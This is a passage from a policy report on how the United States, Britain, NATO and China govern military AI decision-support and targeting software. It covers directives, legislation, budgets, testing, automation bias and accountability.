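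Command responsibility has a similar limit. The doctrine can make commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime, so the commander may have no crime to answer for. The military can still discipline people for poor judgement, but this does not correct errors in a database that other commanders also use.

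Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want mandatory legal reviews of decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare". Lawyers would then examine the software before anyone used it, as they do with a new weapon. Software is harder to review than a bullet, whose effects stay much the same after approval. An update can change targeting software's error rates, which partly determine whether a force can use it lawfully. The review would be useful only if the lawyers saw the test results and repeated it after important updates.

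### The January strategy and section 1533

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. Courtney lists the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects", which include AI agents for battle management and decision support, AI-enabled simulations, and wider access to AI at every level of classification. The central AI office can order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Programme managers must use modular designs that other companies can connect to without the main contractor's help, which should reduce dependence on one supplier.

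The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of its instructions may make over-reliance worse. The department's cost assessment office will review the funding of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems. A headquarters that practises without AI to maintain its own skills could therefore put its exercise budget at risk. It could probably avoid this by running the same exercise with and without the software.

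Three weeks before the strategy, the president signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Section 1533 orders the defence secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to assess and oversee AI models across the department. The team must write a framework with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. Section 1512 gives the department 180 days, until mid-June, to adopt an AI cybersecurity policy covering threats such as tampering with models and stealing their data. Another section provides for "sandboxes", separate environments where staff can try out AI.

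It is unclear whether the department met the June deadline for the team. The framework could fill an important gap in the department's detailed test guidance, which does not cover generative AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime, since units already use generative AI in operations.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration and has four "pillars". The last column applies these pillars to the invented launcher software.

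| Pillar | Main instruction | Possible effect on the launcher software |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Remove unnecessary barriers and provide the most advanced models without delay | The headquarters gets new models sooner |
| Adaptation | Adapt commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers | Engineers can adjust an existing detector to local terrain |
| Assurance | Test that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and stop suppliers from disabling or materially changing them without approval | The supplier cannot secretly replace the model |
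| Accountability | Do not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance | The commander answers for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties |

The memorandum's accountability pillar makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not mention mistaken strikes. Elsewhere, the memorandum stresses the chain of command and expresses hope that AI will help limit harm to civilians.

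The assurance pillar also does not address automation bias. Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability are all properties of the system, and the launcher software could have all four while tired analysts still approved its few wrong entries. The memorandum comes closest to addressing this problem by ordering a training curriculum by 3 October, which must cover the limitations of AI as well as its capabilities.

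*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) sees the memorandum as an attempt to require both speed and safeguards. The text partly supports CFR's view, because it sets deadlines for test methods and security standards as well as for faster purchasing. But units can adopt new models before those safeguards are written, so the deadlines offer less protection than safeguards already in force would.

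NSPM-11 may further divide responsibility for testing. It orders the defence secretary, working through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days. The section 1533 team has to write testing procedures for the department, and the services already have their own standards of evidence. A shared standard would let the services interpret one another's test results, but if these efforts produce several standards, a programme manager could choose the least demanding one.

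### The overdue revision

NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 text, which has no rules for decision support, therefore seems to remain in force.

In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the Pentagon's short deadline for revising its autonomous weapons policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He asked how the new version would guard against harm from autonomous weapons and from decision-support systems' targeting recommendations. He also pointed out that an accident could lead a host country to close its bases to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident.

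Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon before his study of West Point cadets appeared, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and that the current directive could already adapt to new technology. But he also saw a chance for Congress to write the central role of human judgement into law. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite on its own.

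### Congress and the 2027 act

The Senate Armed Services Committee included detailed rules on military AI in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that endorses wider use of the technology but requires "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and switch it to manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

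Parts of the bill would apply to decision support. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it does not define that judgement in detail. A commander who approved a target after 20 seconds might argue that this was enough. The records and incident reports would probably be more useful, because investigators could use them to compare how long people looked at good and bad recommendations.

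The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that use. Another section of the first bill, from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would order a study of how AI affects essential military skills. The committee also assigned the operational test office to check that systems work against realistic enemies. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

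The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, which would have to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. Both chambers published versions that day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The Senate's AI rules will take legal effect only if both chambers pass them in the same bill and it becomes law.

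The U.S. House of Representatives' text has several sections on testing. One covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, whose public versions disappeared in 2026. Others cover a shared store of test data and an alternative test route for some programmes. Publishing the reports again would let outsiders see more of what the office's remaining staff found, though it would not restore the staff the office has lost.

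### The case against heavy review

Troops go without a useful tool while officials review it. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and there is evidence of waste. Authorising software for a network is already slow, and Courtney points out that the Army may have to authorise the same software separately for its office network and for use in the field. Rules also go out of date, and Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a new AI policy could be obsolete within six months.

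A rule can also discourage people from trying something it allows. According to War on the Rocks, many Pentagon staff believed that Directive 3000.09 prohibited autonomous weapons, although it bans none. An engineer who believes a weapon is banned will not propose it, so review records will not show the resulting delay. Extending the directive to decision support could similarly discourage work on planning tools unless the department explained clearly what the directive allowed.

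However, the directive's senior review cannot have slowed Maven, because Maven is not a weapon under the directive. Most of the documented delay comes from repeated paperwork, which officials could cut while keeping independent tests. If three services each take four months to authorise a tool, one after another, the last gets it after a year. If the second and third services instead accepted the first one's evidence and each spent a month testing the tool on their own equipment and terrain, all three would have it within six months.

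Hegseth's strategy instead relies on waivers, which a board considers every month. The board may clear an obstacle quickly, but Courtney points out that it deals with problems one at a time and only after they arise. Courtney proposes a standing certification route with several tiers. A program that summarises supply reports could pass quickly, while one that ranks targets would need tests with users under time pressure. Tiered certification seems a better answer to delay than removing the same checks from both kinds of program.

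### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States also made an international promise about automation bias when it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers military AI in general, including decision support. Endorsing states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They should also have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

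The declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states comply. It also leaves the content of the training to each government. The curriculum that NSPM-11 orders could formally satisfy the declaration even if it were only a general course. After one such course, doctors still followed planted errors. The department would have to test Maven's users before and after the training to find out whether it works.

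## How Britain, NATO and China manage military AI

Britain and most other NATO members have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration, but China has not. Britain, its NATO allies and China all want software that merges sensor reports and helps commanders choose targets. They differ in who decides what to buy, who pays and who is held responsible for a mistake.

| | Britain | NATO | China |
|---|---|---|---|
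| Who defines the need | The Chief of the Defence Staff, for all the services | NATO's two strategic commands for shared needs, each ally for its own forces | The Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body |
| Who holds the money | The Ministry of Defence, within Treasury limits | Mostly national governments, with a small common budget | The commission, from a budget with few published details |
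| Who tests | Project teams and users, under the ministry's rules | NATO bodies for shared systems, each ally for its own | Military and industry bodies that publish few results |
| Who is accountable | Commanders and named AI officers, under ministers who answer to Parliament | NATO commanders, and each ally for its own forces | Commanders and political officers, who answer to the party |
| What outsiders see | Spending plans, audits and the main AI rules | General principles and some purchases, often without prices | Official statements and unclassified procurement notices |

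### Britain's digital targeting web

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the services. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a set of connected systems that will support human decisions. In one example from POST, a ground radar detects a suspected tank and the software shows a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the software suggests the best weapon within reach. The government promised a first usable version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027.

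The ministry has also changed who makes decisions. It merged 17 organisations into four areas, according to *The Defence Investment Plan* (Ministry of Defence, 2026). The Chief of the Defence Staff now has authority over the design of the whole force, and the National Armaments Director runs procurement. The permanent secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, is accountable for spending and must judge a new project affordable before work starts. This system is more centralised than the American one, in which each service approves its own requirements. Centralisation should make incompatible purchases less likely, but the Army, Navy and Royal Air Force still have separate digital projects that need connecting.

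Like the American reformers, the ministry gives companies problems to solve instead of specifications. Its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (Ministry of Defence, 2026) sets out six, including combining data, making decisions faster, and providing skills and training. None of the six is specifically about testing the AI's advice, though several could include it.

Over the four years to March 2030, the ministry plans to spend £1.8 billion on the targeting web and £5.5 billion on the digital backbone, the networks and computing that support it. The main projects it lists account for only £1.16 billion of this. Separately, it lists £300 million for projects focused on AI:

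| Project | £ million over four years |
|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID, for rapid work on planning, intelligence and drone swarms | 100 |
| Project FRONTIER and related work, including decision-support applications | 100 |
| Command software for the Army | 80 |
| Analysis of underwater surveillance data | 20 |

These projects cost just under $400 million in total, whereas the United States requested more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven in 2027 alone. The comparison understates British spending because other programmes, including the targeting web, also contain AI. The list gives no separate figure for tests or user training, a cost the ministry's ethics advisers had discussed two years earlier. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (Ministry of Defence, 2024) state, "Responsible AI is not free", and add that budgets have to cover training, skills and technical assurance.

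British officials have more freedom than American ones to move money between projects, because Parliament approves defence spending in broad totals. However, the ministry has separate limits for running costs and capital, and the Treasury restricts transfers from capital to running costs. In Britain too, the invented launcher programme could therefore find it hard to switch from buying servers to renting cloud computing.

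### Delays and the money after 2030

The investment plan came out on 30 June 2026, a year after the review. In *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan*, published on 25 November, the National Audit Office found that the government had struggled to reconcile rising costs with the available budget. It credited the ministry with better cost estimates and a more transparent process within government, but concluded that the ministry had not resolved how to deal with future cost pressures.

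In June, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that the lack of a credible military spending plan was raising prices and damaging Britain's credibility with allies, according to Public Finance's *Military spending plan delays undermine credibility with allies, PAC warns* (2026). The digital backbone was already behind schedule, and POST warned that further delay could hold up the targeting web. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that British commandos have helped to test a first version of the web in Norway. This is progress, but a trial with one force does not show that the web can connect all the services.

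The plan has survived a change of government. Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Wes Streeting is the third defence secretary since the start of the summer, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The October budget fully funded the plan but postponed decisions on how defence spending would reach 3 per cent of national income, as the chair of Parliament's Defence Committee complained in the committee's *Budget* (2026).

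The postponed decisions matter a great deal for the targeting web because the largest sums planned for it are the least certain. The ministry plans to spend at least £17 billion on the web and the backbone between 2030 and 2035, or £3.4 billion a year, compared with about £1.9 billion a year until then. Aviation Week's *UK Defense Plans Lack Detail After 2030, Auditors Warn* reports that auditors say the plan lacks detail after 2030 and warn of a "bow wave" of spending pressure. The ministry must report its progress to Parliament each year, starting by July 2027.

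### Britain's rules on dependable AI

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2024). The ministry issued the current version in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry, so it covers decision support, which the American directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. According to a summary of the same title in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the rulebook requires AI to follow the law and five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. The rulebook also gives guidance on assurance, meaning the evidence that a system is fit for use.

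UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. A unit with a faulty detector therefore has someone to contact, which Maven's users may lack. But an officer who oversees a whole organisation cannot examine every recommendation. For the launcher software, the officer could ask whether anyone had measured its error rates in forests, but the commander would still be responsible for each strike.

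There is little public evidence on how well the rules work. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements and identifies practical difficulties in applying them. It analyses the text, so it cannot show how often projects comply. Britain also has no close equivalent of the American operational test office. The National Audit Office is independent but mainly examines value for money.

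Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the UK Ministry of Defence has no central record of where AI is used in those documents and leaves staff to verify what the software produces. At least 20,000 people in British defence have AI tools in their everyday software. If some of them accept wrong answers, the ministry cannot use central records to estimate how many do or to find the tasks where it happens most.

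The main dispute is about targeting. According to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, the British Army has given contracts to 26 companies under an arrangement for software that supports the "Decide" stage of targeting. The ministry's policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase the campaign group considers too vague to mean anything. Its director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting would "inevitably" kill more civilians. His claim goes beyond the evidence, since better identification could also prevent some deaths. Overton (2026) makes a more practical criticism in *Autonomous military targeting*, which is that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. Without such records, neither the ministry nor its critics can tell whether the software makes strikes safer.

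### How NATO turns shared needs into national targets

NATO owns few forces, so it plans mostly by persuading 32 governments to buy what the alliance needs. Its defence planning runs in four-year cycles. Governments first agree what kinds of operation the alliance must be able to carry out. NATO's two strategic commands calculate the forces needed, compare them with what allies have and divide the requirement among those allies. An ally can argue about its share, but it cannot block its own targets if all the others agree. Each ally then decides what to buy, and NATO reviews its progress.

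NATO defence ministers approved the latest capability targets in June 2025, but the details are classified. NATO can embarrass a government that misses its targets, but cannot make it spend the money. The process also suits brigades and air-defence batteries better than software, since two allies could each provide the headquarters NATO asked for and still be unable to exchange a map.

NATO can solve part of this problem by buying a system itself. Allies pay into common budgets under a formula based on national income. These budgets came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the allies' combined defence spending. They fund NATO's headquarters, networks and some shared infrastructure, while each ally pays for its own troops and equipment. NATO can therefore use common funds to buy software for one of its headquarters, but Britain or Poland would pay most of the cost of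 connecting its own brigades to it.

### NATO's version of Maven

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys much of the alliance's technology, completed the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Breaking Defense reported in *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) that the price is secret and that Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, was due to start using the system within 30 days of the announcement in April. NATO's common funds, to which every member country contributes, probably paid for the system, since it serves NATO's own headquarters.

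Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition, and that the purchase took six months, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. NATO's military headquarters told her that Maven was already "active and proven" across nine member nations. That was good reason to expect it to work with allies' data, but it doesn't show how often Maven makes errors. Without a competition, NATO also had no rival product to compare with Maven, and it may now find changing supplier as difficult as the Pentagon would.

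After the purchase, selected staff at an exercise centre in Norway learned to use the system in August 2025 so that they could include it in the exercises they direct, according to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). Those exercises could include tests with planted errors. Vice Admiral Morley was cautious about the system's promise, telling Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

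NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability, and has a review board to help put them into practice. The principles are political commitments, which allies apply to their own forces through national rules.

### One platform, different national rules

Allies that share a map can be bound by different rules about what they may attack on it. Britain, for example, has ratified the 1977 protocol that sets out detailed duties to protect civilians in war, but the United States has not. Governments also set their own rules of engagement. In past coalition air campaigns, allies appointed "red card holders", officers who could refuse to let their country's forces take part in a particular strike.

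Suppose a NATO headquarters has 100 possible launchers on its map. Country A allows a strike if the software's confidence is at least 80 per cent, while Country B requires a second sensor to confirm the launcher. Of the 100 possible launchers, 70 meet A's rule, 40 meet B's and 30 meet both. If A's aircraft need B's tankers to reach the launchers, and B applies its rule to any strike it supports, the two countries can attack only 30 of them together, however fast the software is.

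The greater danger is that one country will misunderstand another's entry. If an analyst in country A marks a launcher as "confirmed" because of the software's score, a commander in country B may assume that a second sensor has seen it, and unknowingly rely on the score. The entry should therefore show which country approved it, under which rule and on what evidence.

A headquarters could also get round B's refusals by passing the refused targets to A. This would be legitimate if A had better evidence or only B's political limits stood in the way. But if it became routine, the least demanding ally would in effect set the standard for the whole coalition. To detect this, NATO would have to log refusals as well as approvals. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, also identifies automation and shorter decision times as sources of friction in targeting.

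Dependence on one platform also exposes America's allies to American disputes, such as the one over Claude, which could force Palantir to change software the allies use. Britain wants its own targeting web to be "sovereign", which would protect it from some of these changes. But it would then have to make sure that its web could exchange data with NATO's Maven, or the alliance would again have to connect separate national systems.

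### What China's notices show

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, belong to the Communist Party rather than the state. The Central Military Commission, chaired by the party leader, Xi Jinping, sets priorities for the forces and oversees development of their equipment. The official aims are public but general. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities in his report to the 2022 party congress.

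For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET searched more than 66,000 procurement notices that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about 0.5 per cent of the total, and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included systems for command and control, intelligence analysis and target recognition.

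Two later CSET studies cover 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, analysed 2,857 AI-related contract award notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Emelia Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of requests for proposals and found demand for tools that merge sensor data and support commanders' decisions. Chinese units evidently want much the same functions as Maven's users do.

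The notices are good evidence of demand but weak evidence of capability, because they show what a unit requested and which supplier it chose, not whether the software worked or anyone used it. They omit secret contracts, which probably include many of the most important targeting systems. The studies used different search methods, so the rise from 343 contracts to 2,857 awards does not measure how fast purchases grew. China's published defence budget, about 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, has no line for AI, so it cannot be used to check the estimates.

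### Party control and trust in AI

Chinese commanders share authority with political officers, and party committees make the major decisions in their units. Decision-support software that let a distant headquarters watch every unit would strengthen central control, but a system that chose targets or plans by itself would take decisions away from the people the party has appointed to make them.

Doubts about Chinese officers' skills make AI advice more attractive. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, described a common Chinese self-criticism called the "five incapables", which holds that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. A headquarters with such officers might gain a lot from good software,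 but those officers would also be the least able to notice when it was wrong.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and war. The specialists who wrote them worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for military use. The articles predate the current models, and some of the writers may have stressed weaknesses to win research money, but the articles are still evidence against the idea that China's military will hand decisions to AI without hesitation.

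There is no good public measure of how Chinese officers behave when AI advice is wrong. The nine-country aircraft experiment included urban Chinese adults but not soldiers. China's diplomats have called for human control of weapons that use AI, and in 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot learn from either commitment how long a Chinese analyst has to check a target.

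### Institutions and secrecy

Some of these differences would remain even if every document were public. NATO would still depend on national governments for most of its forces, British ministers would still face questions in Parliament, and China's military would still answer to the party. These institutions affect who can stop a bad system. A British audit can embarrass a minister into acting, and a NATO member can keep its own forces out of a strike. In China, a commander who distrusts a system the leadership favours has no independent parliament or court to turn to.

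Other apparent differences may come mostly from what each publishes. Much more is known about failures in American programmes because GAO, inspectors and journalists report them, not necessarily because American systems fail more often. China may test its systems without publishing the results. Britain and NATO have not published error rates for their targeting software either, so outsiders cannot rank the three on accuracy or on how well their officers catch mistakes.

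All three keep some information secret, but they differ in who outside the military can see it. The British ministry left its most sensitive capabilities out of the investment plan but promised to brief bodies such as the National Audit Office on them. NATO's auditors report to the member governments. The Chinese military's auditors report to the Central Military Commission, which also sets the priorities and controls the money.
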